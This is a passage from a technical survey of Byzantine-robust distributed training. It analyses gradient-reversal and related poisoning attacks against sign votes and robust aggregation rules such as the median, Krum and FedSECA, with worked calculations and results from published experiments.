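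The codes also saved time, despite the extra computation. The table gives the minutes needed to reach a given test accuracy. With 5 workers, "low" redundancy means an average of 2.5 parts per worker and "high" means 3.8. With 9 workers, the averages are 2 and 3.

| Attackers / workers | Target accuracy | Plain vote | Low redundancy | High redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 5 | 85% | 191 | 119 | 137 |
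| 2 / 9 | 85% | 208 | 137 | 149 |
| 2 / 5 | 79% | never | 56 | 59 |
| 3 / 9 | 79% | 750 | 352 | 123 |

With 2 attackers among 5 workers, the plain vote never reached 60%. The high-redundancy code in that row is the deterministic one from the example above, which guarantees protection against only one attacker but still worked well against two. In the hardest test, where 4 of 9 workers were attackers, the largest possible minority, a Bernoulli code finished more than 20 points ahead of the plain vote.

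A worker that processes three mini-batches would send better signs even if no other worker shared its data, so some of this gain could come from the extra computation. Sohn and colleagues checked this by halving the mini-batches. The coded runs then needed only 1.25 or 1.5 times the computation of the plain vote, but were still 20 to 30 points ahead. The extra data is unlikely to explain that gap, so sharing data probably helped by making the honest workers agree.

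The random codes still divide the work unevenly. With nine workers and an average of two parts each, about one worker in ten would receive no data, while others would have four or five parts and make the rest wait.

### Group votes in DETOX and ByzShield

*DETOX* (Rajput, Wang and colleagues) applies redundancy to full-precision gradients. It divides the workers into groups of $r$, and all the workers in a group compute the same gradient. For each group, the server accepts the vector that most of the workers sent. It then applies a second rule, such as the coordinate-wise median, to the accepted vectors.

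An attacker's scale has no effect on the vote within a group. Honest workers return identical vectors, so $-0.1g$ and $-1000g$ both fail to match $g$. But two attackers in a group of three can win the vote by sending the same $-cg$, which then reaches the second rule at full scale.

The experiments used 45 workers in 15 groups of three, with 5 attackers. If the attackers are placed in groups at random, they win an average of 0.43 of the 15 group votes, or 3%, although they make up 11% of the workers. If an adversary can choose which workers to control, it can put two attackers in each of two groups and win 13% of the votes, slightly more than the 11% it would have without grouping.

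The method's theory therefore depends on random placement. The main theorem in *DETOX* (2019) also requires groups of at least five workers and an attacker fraction below 1/40, so it does not cover the experiments. A separate bound for groups of three does cover them.

Rajput and colleagues found that reversed gradients were a much weaker attack than the alternative they tested, in which attackers hide small shifts within the normal spread of honest gradients. The median, Multi-Krum and Bulyan (a stricter relative of Krum) all withstood the reversal without DETOX's grouping. Adding DETOX mainly saved time. With the median, for instance, it made training ResNet-18 to 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 about five times faster. Their definition of the reversal attack allows any scale $c$ above zero.

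They also combined DETOX with signSGD, but tested this version against attackers that sent −1 in every coordinate. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 35% to 79%. This shows that group votes can protect a sign vote against a fixed bias, but not whether they can protect it against attackers that reverse their signs.

*ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2021) assumes that the adversary knows which worker has which data and picks which workers to control accordingly. It therefore distributes the data so that any two workers share few parts. For 15 workers, the server divides each batch into 25 parts and gives each part to three workers. It chooses the workers using Latin squares, grids in which every symbol occurs once in each row and column. Any two workers then share at most one part, so two attackers can win at most one of the 25 votes.

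The table gives the largest share of the server's inputs that attackers can corrupt among 15 workers.

| Attackers | No redundancy | DETOX grouping | ByzShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 4 | 27% | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 32% |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| 7 | 47% | 60% | 56% |

ByzShield is clearly better than both alternatives when there are few attackers, but with 6 or 7, redundancy does more harm than good. Seven attackers are a minority of the workers, yet they can win 14 of the 25 group votes, which no second-stage median or majority vote could correct. Election Coding's deterministic codes avoid this problem because many of their workers process all the data.

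Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy tested reversed gradients on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and five copies of each part. Every method defended well against a few attackers. With 9 attackers, DETOX combined with a median-based rule stayed at 10% accuracy because the attackers held a majority in three of its five groups. ByzShield still reached a relatively high accuracy, although Multi-Krum without redundancy did better. ByzShield's corrupted share was 36%, the same as the attackers' share of the workers, so computing each part five times did not reduce it.

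In a run under a different attack, training took 10.8 hours with ByzShield, compared with 4 hours with DETOX and 3.1 hours with a plain median. ByzShield's workers also send a separate gradient for each part, which loses much of the communication saving that makes sign votes attractive. Both ByzShield and DETOX were compared with signSGD under constant attacks instead of reversal.

Duplicated work can also expose attackers. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2023) describes a later scheme that splits each batch into one part for every possible set of $r$ workers. With 7 workers and sets of three, there are 35 parts, and every pair of workers shares some of them. The server flags any worker whose gradients differ from those of more than $b$ others. A worker that always reverses its gradients differs from every honest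 worker, so the server would flag it in the first round. The scheme needs large batches because the number of parts grows quickly with the number of workers.

### Weighting each worker by its error rate

Weighted voting needs no duplicated computation. Park and Lee (2024), in *SignSGD with Federated Defense*, treat each worker as a noisy communication channel. The true sign of a coordinate goes in, and the worker's vote comes out, wrong with probability $q$. If $q$ is known, a plus vote is $(1-q)/q$ times as likely when the true sign is plus as when it is minus. For independent workers these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The best decision is then the weighted vote

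$$\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n w_i s_i\Big),\qquad w_i=\ln\frac{1-q_i}{q_i},$$

where $s_i$ is worker $i$'s vote, either $+1$ or $-1$.

An honest worker with an error rate of 0.3 gets a weight of $\ln(0.7/0.3)=+0.85$. If another worker computes equally noisy signs but reverses them, its error rate is 0.7 and its weight is −0.85. Suppose the honest worker votes plus and the reversing worker votes minus. A plain vote is tied, but the weighted total is $2\ln(0.7/0.3)=1.69$, so plus is the true sign with 84% probability. If both vote plus, the weighted total is zero, because their estimates disagreed before the reversal.

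The server gets the same information from this reversing worker as from an honest one. In the opening example with five workers, the right weights would raise the accuracy of the vote from 58% back to 84%. Full duplication achieves the same accuracy but requires five times the computation.

An attacker that knows the true gradient and always reverses it would give the server even more information. Its error rate is 1, so once the server has identified it, flipping its vote always gives the right sign, whereas an honest worker is right only 70% of the time. Its ideal weight is minus infinity, and even an estimated error rate of 0.99 would give it a weight of −4.6, which outweighs five honest workers combined.

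### The random sign-flip attack

A reversing attacker can avoid helping the server by becoming unpredictable. In the random sign-flip attack, which Park and Lee call the stochastic sign flip attack, a compromised worker computes its signs honestly and then flips each one with probability $r$. This changes its error rate from $q$ to

$$q'=q+r(1-2q).$$

Full reversal is $r=1$. At $r=\tfrac12$ the new error rate is one half for any $q$, so the vote carries no information and its weight is $\ln 1=0$.

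The next table applies this to 15 workers, each with an original error rate of 0.3, of which 6 are compromised. It assumes the server has the error rates.

| $r$ | Error rate of a compromised worker | Weight | Plain vote right | Weighted vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | +0.85 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | +0.41 | 90% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 84% | 90% |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | −0.41 | 75% | 91% |
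| 1 | 0.7 | −0.85 | 64% | 95% |

Full reversal does the most damage to a plain vote but does not harm the weighted one. Random flipping is the strongest of these attacks on the weighted vote, but even then the server does as well as if only the 9 honest workers voted.

Park and Lee tested the method with 15 workers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using mini-batches of 64 and giving all workers the same mixture of classes. Their accuracy curves match the calculation. Under full reversal, the plain vote lost a lot of accuracy as they added attackers. The weighted vote stayed close to its attack-free accuracy as long as honest workers were the majority, but failed to converge with 9 attackers.

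At $r=\tfrac12$, the weighted vote gradually became less accurate but stayed better than the plain vote. Both still learned with 12 attackers, because random votes tend to cancel out and three honest workers remained. With 6 attackers, the plain vote became steadily less accurate as $r$ rose from 0 to 1. The weighted vote was most accurate at $r=0$ and $r=1$, and slightly less accurate in between.

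Their convergence theory supports the same ordering. Under full reversal, the weighted vote's bound on the probability of a wrong decision is the same as without attackers, and at $r=\tfrac12$ it is the bound for the honest workers alone. The theory also gives both votes the same convergence rate at $r=\tfrac12$, which overstates how well the plain vote performs. The attackers' votes are random at that point, and the weighted vote ignores them, while the plain vote counts them and relies on them cancelling out. As a result, the weighted vote is right 90% of the time in the table and the plain vote 84%.

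### The first rounds

In practice, the server has no access to the true signs, so it cannot measure error rates directly. It instead estimates each worker's $q$ as the fraction of that worker's votes that differ from the result of the weighted vote. All weights start at 1, so the first round is an unweighted vote. During an initial phase, the server pools the disagreements over all coordinates. Afterwards it keeps a separate estimate for each worker and coordinate, or nearly 13 million estimates for 15 workers and the CIFAR network's 850,000 parameters.

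This procedure can correct itself after a poor start. With 6 reversing workers among 15 and an original error rate of 0.3, as before, the first vote is right 64% of the time. An honest worker disagrees with the result in 35% of coordinates and a reversing worker in 47%, partly because each worker's own vote pulls the result towards it. Their new weights are +0.61 and +0.13. The reversing workers' weights are still positive, but small enough that the second vote is right 88% of the time. These workers disagree with that result in 64% of coordinates, which raises their two-round average to 55% and makes their weight negative.

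If the server used plain votes throughout the initial phase, the reversing workers would stay at 47% and keep a small positive weight. This probably explains why accuracy fell when Park and Lee tried that change on CIFAR-10 with 6 reversing workers, as their appendix reports, while the original procedure lost almost no accuracy. The length of the initial phase made little difference unless it was very short, such as 10 rounds. They used 50 rounds for MNIST, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100.

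Attackers that know the true gradient could make this procedure favour them over the honest workers. If the 6 attackers vote against the true sign every time, the first vote is right only when at least 8 of the 9 honest workers are, which happens 20% of the time. The attackers therefore agree with the result 80% of the time and receive a weight of +1.41, while honest workers disagree with it slightly more than half the time and receive a weight of −0.15. The attackers then decide every coordinate in the second round, and each later round reinforces the wrong weights. The weighted vote would then do worse than a plain vote, which would still be right 20% of the time.

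This calculation assumes the same error rate in every coordinate, and Park and Lee tested only blind attackers. Still, the calculation suggests that in the first rounds the share of attackers must stay below the plain vote's limit of $1-1/(2p)$, which Akoun and Meyer derived for omniscient attackers. With 6 attackers among 15 workers, honest workers would have to be right more than 83% of the time.

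The published version of *SignSGD with Federated Defense* (2024) requires an honest majority to keep the same convergence rate. Its theorem also assumes that the ratio of each estimated weight to the true weight stays within fixed bounds. If the server learns a weight with the wrong sign, the ratio is negative and the theorem no longer gives a useful bound. An honest majority is therefore necessary against consistent reversal but may not be sufficient.

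### Attackers that change their behaviour

The attackers in Park and Lee's experiments were the same workers throughout. An attacker could instead build a good record first. If it votes honestly for 1,000 rounds with an error rate of 0.3 and then starts reversing its votes, its error rate rises to 0.7. The server averages over the whole history, so its estimate of the error rate would take another 1,000 rounds to reach one half, even if every result in that period were correct. Until then, the attacker's reversed votes would have a positive weight.

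The opposite switch is also harmful. A worker that has a weight of −4.6 from always reversing its sign can start sending the true one. The server would then count each correct vote as strong evidence for the wrong sign, enough to overrule five honest workers. Averaging over only recent rounds would let the server detect either switch sooner, but it would make the separate estimates for each coordinate noisier. Capping the weights would limit the damage a single worker can do. These are inferences from the formula, and Park and Lee's experiments do not test them.

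In *Stochastic-Sign SGD*, the server keeps a credit for each worker and uses it to weight that worker's vote. The method aims to judge workers early in training, when gradients are large and the randomised vote can tolerate more attackers. According to Park and Lee, it gives suspected attackers a weight of zero, whereas their own method can make the weight negative.

In *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, weighting the votes kept accuracy on MNIST close to the attack-free level with up to 3 attackers. On CIFAR-10, the unweighted version diverged with 5 attackers, while the weighted version lost almost no accuracy. With 10 attackers, it was still more accurate than the unweighted version with one attacker.

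Ignoring a reversing worker wastes the information in its votes. With 6 reversing workers among 15, the vote would be right 90% of the time instead of 95%. But a worker with a weight of zero cannot do harm by suddenly becoming honest, and if the server wrongly flags an honest worker, it loses that worker's vote rather than counting it backwards. Park and Lee compared the two methods under full reversal with 6 attackers, along with Election Coding and a version of signSGD with added noise. Park and Lee's method reached the highest accuracy, as expected when attackers never change their behaviour.

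The risk of mistaking an honest worker for an attacker is higher on heterogeneous data, because an honest worker with unusual data may disagree with the majority in many coordinates. A negative weight would then move the model against that worker's data, whereas a zero weight would only leave the data out. Park and Lee's experiments cannot show how often honest workers would be mistaken for attackers in this way, because all their workers had similar data.

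*FedSECA* (Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues, 2025) also weights each worker by how well its signs match those of the others. It then elects a sign for each coordinate and combines only the gradient values that have that sign. In a comparison with 10 other aggregation rules under 7 attacks on 3 datasets, each of the other rules failed against at least some attacks, and FedSECA was more robust overall. Because it combines gradient values after the election, it also needs protection against large magnitudes.

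## Do robust substitutes for the average stop the attack?

Majority voting limits each attacker's influence by discarding gradient magnitudes. Robust aggregation rules keep the workers' full-precision gradients and replace only the average. They limit how far a very large reversed gradient can move the update, but several of them accept small reversed gradients, and in some tests they do worse than the average.

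### The rules

Let $v_1,\dots,v_n$ be the messages the server receives, of which $f$ come from attackers.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the $n$ values sent for each parameter. It tolerates any minority of attackers (up to 12 out of 25, for example) in the sense that its output always lies within the range of the honest values.

The trimmed mean also works one coordinate at a time. The server sorts the values, drops the $b$ largest and the $b$ smallest, and averages the rest:

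$$\frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b} v_{(i),j},$$

where $v_{(i),j}$ is the $i$-th smallest value in coordinate $j$. It needs $b$ to be at least $f$, so it too can allow up to 12 attackers out of 25, but somebody has to choose $b$ in advance.

Krum compares whole vectors. It gives each message a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and outputs the message with the lowest score:

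$$K_i=\sum_{k\in N_i}\lVert v_i-v_k\rVert^2 .$$

Krum requires $n>2f+2$, which allows at most 11 attackers out of 25. Multi-Krum averages the $L$ messages with the lowest scores, often with $L=n-f$, and has the same limit. Both need an estimate of $f$.

The geometric median, in symbols, is

$$\arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^n \lVert z-v_i\rVert .$$

The distances are not squared, so each message pulls on the result with the same strength however far away it is. If all honest workers send exactly $g$, together they can hold the result there against a pull of up to $n-f$, while the attackers' combined pull is $f$. The result therefore stays at $g$ as long as honest workers are the majority, however much the attackers scale their messages.

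### Nine numbers at two scales

Suppose three of nine workers are attackers. In one coordinate the six honest values have a mean of 1, and each attacker sends $-c$. In the first case the honest values are close together (0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3). In the second they are widely spread (−3, −1, 0.5, 2, 3 and 4.5). The table gives the output of each rule, with $b=3$ for the trimmed mean and $L=6$ for Multi-Krum.

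| Rule | Agreement, $c=10$ | Agreement, $c=0.1$ | Spread, $c=10$ | Spread, $c=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2.67 | 0.63 | −2.67 | 0.63 |
| Median | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Geometric median | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.17 | 0.1 |
| Krum | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

(With a single coordinate, the geometric median is just the median. The two differ only for longer vectors.)

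Every substitute works at both scales when the honest workers agree, but the results depend on the rule when they don't. Krum and Multi-Krum discard the attackers at $c=10$ because their messages are so far from the honest ones. At $c=0.1$ Krum outputs the attackers' value, because each attacker scores 1.17 and the best honest score, 3.33, is higher. The attackers' scores are low because each one is at distance zero from the other two and close to two honest values.

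With the median and the trimmed mean, a large reversal does more damage than a small one, up to a limit set by the honest workers' own spread. These rules sort each coordinate, so the result depends on which side an extreme value is on but not on how far out it lies. Three values far below the rest therefore shift the middle downwards. At $c=10$ the median lands on an honest value of −1, while at $c=0.1$ it can fall no further than −0.1. The saying that large reversals are easier to reject than small ones applies to rules that measure distance between whole vectors, not to rules that sort each coordinate.

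### Why Krum prefers a small reversal

Inner product manipulation, the attack from *Fall of Empires*, exploits both weaknesses. All attackers send $-c\,\bar v$, where $\bar v$ is the mean of the honest messages. They aim to make the inner product of the true gradient and the server's aggregate negative, which gives the attack its name. Xie and colleagues point out that earlier guarantees bounded only the distance between the aggregate and the true gradient. Near a minimum the gradient is short, so an aggregate can be close to it and still point the opposite way.

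A rough calculation shows when Krum falls for this. Let $V$ be the length of $\bar v$, and let $r$ be the typical distance of an honest message from $\bar v$. Two honest messages each have their own noise, and in many dimensions the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between the messages is about $2r^2$. An attacker's message has no noise of its own. Its squared distance from an honest message is about

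$$r^2+(1+c)^2V^2 .$$

If $(1+c)V$ is smaller than the spread $r$, the attacker's message is closer to the honest messages than they are to one another. Krum then selects it even if there is only one attacker. When $r$ is three times $V$, this happens at any scale $c$ below 2.

Adding attackers raises that limit because they all send the same message. With 11 attackers among 25 workers, Krum adds up each message's distances to its 12 nearest neighbours. For an attacker, ten of these distances are zero and two are to honest workers, while an honest worker's 12 neighbours may all be honest. Krum selects an attacker's message if $(1+c)V<\sqrt{11}\,r$. At $r=3V$, this holds for any scale $c$ below about 9.

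The geometric median has a similar weakness. Under the same assumptions, it lands exactly on the attackers' shared message if

$$(1+c)\,V\le \frac{f}{\sqrt{(n-f)^2-f^2}}\;r .$$

For 11 attackers out of 25 and $r=3V$, that covers scales up to 2.8. At larger scales the attackers still pull the result towards themselves but no longer determine its position.

The theorem that Xie and colleagues prove for Krum covers a different case, in which the honest messages all lie within $V$ of their mean. It assumes $n-2f=3$ and a scale small enough that $cV$ doesn't exceed the smallest distance between two honest messages. Krum then selects the reversed mean if

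$$n-f>\frac{2(c+2)^2}{c^2}+2 .$$

At $c=0.1$ this requires more than 884 honest workers, and the experiment had 14. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The calculation above is a better guide to the experiment because mini-batch noise usually makes honest messages spread much more widely.

### Why the median fails at every scale

With an odd number of workers, the sign of the median is the majority sign, so the limits on omniscient attackers derived for voting also apply to the median's sign. The attack's scale can change the size of the median but not its sign.

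With 12 attackers among 25 workers, the median has the right sign in a coordinate only if all 13 honest workers do. If the attackers' values lie below all the honest ones, the median is the smallest honest value. Xie and colleagues prove that its expected value is negative for a positive gradient coordinate $g_j$ whenever

$$|g_j|<\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n-f-1}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise of one worker's estimate. Here that is $0.29\sigma$. For Gaussian noise the true threshold is much higher, because the smallest of 13 values lies on average $1.67\sigma$ below their mean. Five attackers among 25 do less damage. They move the median to the eighth smallest of 20 honest values, about $0.31\sigma$ below the gradient.

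### The CIFAR-10 test

Xie and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with 25 workers and mini-batches of 50, and averaged each result over ten runs. In their main demonstration, the attack began at epoch 100, when the model had already learned a good deal. They used 12 attackers against the median and 11 against Krum, the most each rule allows.

The median failed at scales of 0.1 and 10, as expected from the argument about signs. When the attackers sent zeros, training got stuck, because 12 zeros among 25 values make the median zero unless all 13 honest values have the same sign. Krum failed at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood a scale of 10, consistent with the estimate of about 9 for moderately noisy gradients.

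The failures at small scales are the more damaging result, because a plain average would have kept the right direction. With 11 attackers out of 25, the average retains 52% of the gradient at a scale of 0.1 and 12% at a scale of 1, whereas Krum takes a step uphill.

Earlier experiments had not exposed the median's weakness. They used workers with altered labels, whose gradients probably fell on both sides of the honest gradients and so left the median roughly unchanged.

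### A harder test than reversal

A reversal uses one scale for every coordinate, although some coordinates are much noisier than others. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, designed an attack that adapts to the noise. For each coordinate the attackers estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest values, and they all send

$$\mu_j+z\,\sigma_j .$$

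The attackers can make both estimates from their own workers' data, so they don't need to read other workers' messages. To choose $z$, they work out how many honest workers must have values further out than theirs for the attackers' value to become the median. With 24 attackers among 50 workers, two are enough, and the normal distribution gives $z=1.75$.

In a coordinate where the gradient is a tenth of the noise, a plain flip moves the attackers' value by $0.2\sigma_j$. This attack moves it by $z\sigma_j$, several times as far, but keeps it within the range of honest values. But the shift has the same direction in every coordinate, so in some of them it helps training.

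The widely spread numbers from the table have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.5. If the three attackers each send −1.5, one standard deviation below that mean, the median becomes −1.0, the trimmed mean −0.67, Krum −1.5 and Multi-Krum −1.33. The plain mean is 0.17, the only result with the right sign.

Baruch and colleagues saw the same ordering on CIFAR-10 with 51 workers, about 20% of which were attackers that shifted their values by one standard deviation. Without attackers, the network reached only 59.6% accuracy. The attack caused a relative drop of 28% with plain averaging, 45% with the trimmed mean and 66% with Krum, which left Krum at about 20% accuracy. The drop was 52% with Bulyan, which uses Krum to pick a set of messages and then trims and averages them.

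Baruch and colleagues don't recommend going back to averaging, because a single attacker with a large scale would ruin it. They suggest that attackers have one worker send an enormous message, in case the server averages, while the others stay hidden. The attack is weak on easy tasks, where honest workers agree and attackers can deviate only slightly without standing out. It therefore complements reversal as a test of a defence, since a rule that withstands one attack may well fail against the other.

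### Honest disagreement as cover

Heterogeneous data add to the spread of the honest messages. The usual definition of a robust rule shows why this matters. A rule $A$ has robustness coefficient $\nu$ if, for every possible group $H$ of $n-f$ honest workers,

$$\lVert A(v_1,\dots,v_n)-\bar v\rVert^2\le \nu\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert v_i-\bar v\rVert^2 .$$

The right-hand side is $\nu r^2$, so the definition allows a larger error when the honest workers disagree more. The definition rules out a reversed update only if $\sqrt{\nu}\,r$ is smaller than $V$.

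*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) lists the coefficient $\nu$ for common rules. The geometric median has $\nu=4\big(1+\tfrac{f}{n-2f}\big)^2$, and no rule can have $\nu$ below $\tfrac{f}{n-2f}$. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, these values are 7.1 and 0.33. The guarantee for the geometric median therefore rules out a reversal only if the honest mean is at least 2.7 times as long as the spread. Even an ideal rule needs a ratio of at least 0.58. Workers with very different data may never meet either condition.

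Some of this damage is unavoidable. Suppose the mean squared difference between the honest workers' exact gradients and their average is at most

$$G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla F\rVert^2,$$

where $F$ is the honest workers' average loss. Gaucher and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that no distributed algorithm can guarantee a useful result on all such problems unless

$$\alpha\le\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

The limit on the fraction of attackers is the familiar one half at $B^2=0$, 25% at $B^2=2$, and 10% at $B^2=8$. Even below this limit, attackers can restrict how accurate the result is. With 5 attackers out of 25 and $B^2=0$, there are problems on which any algorithm may stop where the gradient norm is still $0.29\,G$. The server cannot tell an attacker from an honest worker with unusual data, whatever aggregation rule it uses.

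Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, found that honest gradients are skewed on heterogeneous data. Many form a dense cluster on one side of the mean, and a smaller number lie far away on the other. A rule that favours the densest region is therefore biased even without an attacker. Attackers who send messages from inside the cluster increase the bias and make the outlying honest workers look suspicious.

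### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Two additions are meant to reduce the spread of the honest messages before the server applies the robust rule. In bucketing, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed, the server randomly divides the messages into groups of $s$, averages each group and passes the averages to the median, Krum or another rule. The average of a group with only honest members has about $1/s$ of the original squared spread.

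Bucketing also dilutes a small reversal. If an attacker with $c=0.1$ shares a group of two with an honest worker, the group's average is about $0.45\,\bar v$, which still points the right way. At larger scales, grouping hurts because one attacker can spoil a whole group. With 10 attackers among 50 workers and groups of two, about 9 of the 25 groups contain an attacker, so the bad share rises from 20% of workers to 36% of groups. With $f$ attackers among $n$ workers in groups of $s$, a majority of groups is guaranteed to be free of attackers only if $f<n/(2s)$.

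Two attackers also land in the same group by chance in about two out of three rounds. Their average is again a reversed mean without noise, and Krum may select it for the same reason as before.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, from Allouah and colleagues, replaces every message with the average of the $n-f$ messages closest to it, including itself. It is deterministic and keeps the number of inputs the same. For most honest messages, the nearest $n-f$ are mainly honest, so mixing pulls those messages towards the honest mean.

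On the widely spread numbers, mixing replaces each value with the average of its six nearest. At $c=10$, five of the six honest values become exactly 1, the attackers' values become −5.6, and the median rises from −1 to 1. At $c=0.1$, the attackers' values lie in the middle of the honest ones, so mixing averages them with honest values instead of isolating them. The median rises only from −0.1 to 0.2, which corrects the direction but gives a smaller step than the plain average's 0.63.

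### A comparison from 2023

Li, Ngai and Voigt compared these rules in federated learning with 20 devices, 5 of them attackers. The table shows percentage test accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each device took 50 training steps before reporting. The attackers sent the honest mean with its sign flipped, multiplied by 0.5 or 100. In the heterogeneous runs, most devices had no examples of some classes.

| Rule | Similar data, no attack | $c=0.5$ | $c=100$ | Heterogeneous, no attack | $c=0.5$ | $c=100$ |
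|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80 | 76 | 10 | 63 | 57 | 10 |
| Median | 81 | 66 | 65 | 58 | 21 | 17 |
| Trimmed mean | 81 | 73 | 61 | 63 | 31 | 19 |
| Krum | 72 | 55 | 72 | 27 | 10 | 21 |
| Geometric median | 73 | 50 | 70 | 28 | 10 | 10 |

On similar data, the rules differed as they did in the example with nine numbers. Krum and the geometric median lost almost nothing at a scale of 100 and a great deal at 0.5, while the trimmed mean did worse at 100 than at 0.5. When Li, Ngai and Voigt varied the number of attackers, Krum and the geometric median lost about ten points with just one attacker at a scale of 0.5. This agrees with the estimate that a single attacker using a small scale can get the best score under Krum.

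At an attack scale of 0.5, the mean beat every substitute, because 5 attackers among 20 devices need a scale of 3 to stall it. The gap was largest on heterogeneous data, where the median reached 21% and the undefended mean reached 57%. Krum and the geometric median did badly there even without attackers. Krum keeps only one device's update and discards the rest.

Under plain sign flipping, the mean collapsed to 10% on similar data, even though an unscaled flip by a quarter of the workers can't reverse an average. This is probably because the attackers climbed the loss for 50 steps in a row. Gradients tend to grow during the climb, so the final update can be many times longer than an honest one. The median reached 74%, Krum 70% and the trimmed mean 67%. The geometric median also fell to 10%, but a weighted version reached 71%.

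Single results in this study need some caution. When devices reported after every step instead, Krum scored 51% at a scale of 100, compared with 67% without attackers. At that scale, the attackers' messages are too far from the others for Krum to have selected one, so the drop must have another cause, probably variation between runs.

Li, Ngai and Voigt's own method was the most reliable on similar data. It shortens long updates to the median length seen so far, splits the updates into two groups by direction, and averages the larger group. It kept 78% to 79% against both reversals and the plain flip. On heterogeneous data it fell to 53% at a scale of 0.5, 31% at 100 and 24% under the plain flip.

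### Results from 2025 and 2026

Karakulev and colleagues also ran their scale-4 reversals, which had defeated plain averaging, against robust rules. On MNIST with 4 attackers among the 20 devices, every robust rule reached 99%. CIFAR-10 separated them more clearly:

| Rule | 4 attackers | 8 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 85% | 64–65% |
| Trimmed mean | 84% | 63–64% |
| Geometric median | 86% | 74–78% |
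| Multi-Krum | 90% | 88% |
| Bayesian weighting | 89–90% | 88% |

The last row is the paper's own method. The server computes a weighted mean of the updates and their typical distance from it. It uses both to estimate the probability that each device is honest, then repeats the process with those probabilities as the weights until the values settle. The method works out the number of attackers itself, whereas Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean received settings that matched the true number.

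A scale of 4 favours defences that measure distance, because it puts the attackers' updates far from the honest ones. The experiments don't include a small reversal, which would put the attackers' updates near the centre of the honest ones. Multi-Krum would then tend to select them, and the Bayesian method would tend to give them high weights.

Liu and colleagues did test a small one, with 10 attackers among 50 workers and heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data. The figures are the best accuracy reached during training, averaged over five runs.

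| Attack | Multi-Krum | Median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain flip, $c=1$ | 54.8% | 53.7% | 56.0% |
| Reversed honest mean, $c=0.1$ | 47.6% | 51.7% | 55.4% |
| A little is enough | 57.9% | 49.2% | 53.9% |
| Hiding in the dense cluster | 42.9% | 48.3% | 52.9% |

The small reversal clearly damaged Multi-Krum more than the plain flip did, even though it removes less of the gradient from an average. "A little is enough" damaged the median more than the other established attack did. The differences for the geometric median are within the variation between runs. The figures record only the best point in each run, so they would not show whether a model learned well and then collapsed.

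The attack on the dense cluster was the strongest against all three rules. Its advantage was much larger on a small subset of ImageNet, where it cut Multi-Krum's accuracy to 27%, compared with 53% under the small reversal. Nearest-neighbour mixing didn't help against the cluster attack, and the median's accuracy fell from 43% to 40% with mixing. Mixing raised the median's accuracy from 51% to 58% against "A little is enough" but made almost no difference against the plain flip. With bucketing, the cluster attack was still the strongest against Multi-Krum and the geometric median.

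These results make it hard to justify testing with a fixed scale, since the most damaging scale depends on the rule. In their MNIST experiments, Gaucher and colleagues searched for the most damaging scale. They found that training failed with a smaller fraction of attackers when the workers' data differed more, as the theorem on $B^2$ suggests.

### FedSECA: filtering by sign agreement

Benjamin and colleagues compute FedSECA's voting weights from pairs of workers. For each pair, the server counts the coordinates in which their signs match and those in which they differ. A pair agrees if there are more matches. Worker $k$ then gets the weight

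$$\rho_k=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{\text{workers that agree with } k-\text{workers that disagree with } k}{n}\Big),$$

where a worker counts as agreeing with itself.

Suppose two of five workers send the reversed honest mean and the three honest workers agree with one another. Each honest worker has three agreements and two disagreements, which gives it a weight of 0.2. Each attacker has two agreements and three disagreements, so its weight is zero and its scale has no effect. The honest workers need only a slight overall tendency to agree, which can be detected reliably across millions of coordinates.

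The server next limits magnitudes by shortening each vector to the median length and capping each entry at the median magnitude for its coordinate. It keeps only the entries that were among the largest 10% of each worker's gradient. The sign election and averaging then use only these entries. An optional momentum term smooths the result across rounds.

Benjamin and colleagues tested attacks that reverse the honest mean and scale it by about 1.3, with two attackers in each case. The table gives F1 scores, which measure accuracy while accounting for uneven classes and have a maximum of 1.

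| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 workers | EuroSAT, 7 workers | FedISIC, 6 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Krum | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Geometric median | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| FedSECA | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.46 |

EuroSAT contains satellite images, and FedISIC contains images of skin lesions. The scale of 1.3 was too small to reverse the plain mean in any of the three settings. On CIFAR-10, however, the mean retained only 8% of the gradient, and the model learned nothing. On the other two datasets, the mean retained 34% and 23% and beat all the older rules. It also beat FedSECA on FedISIC.

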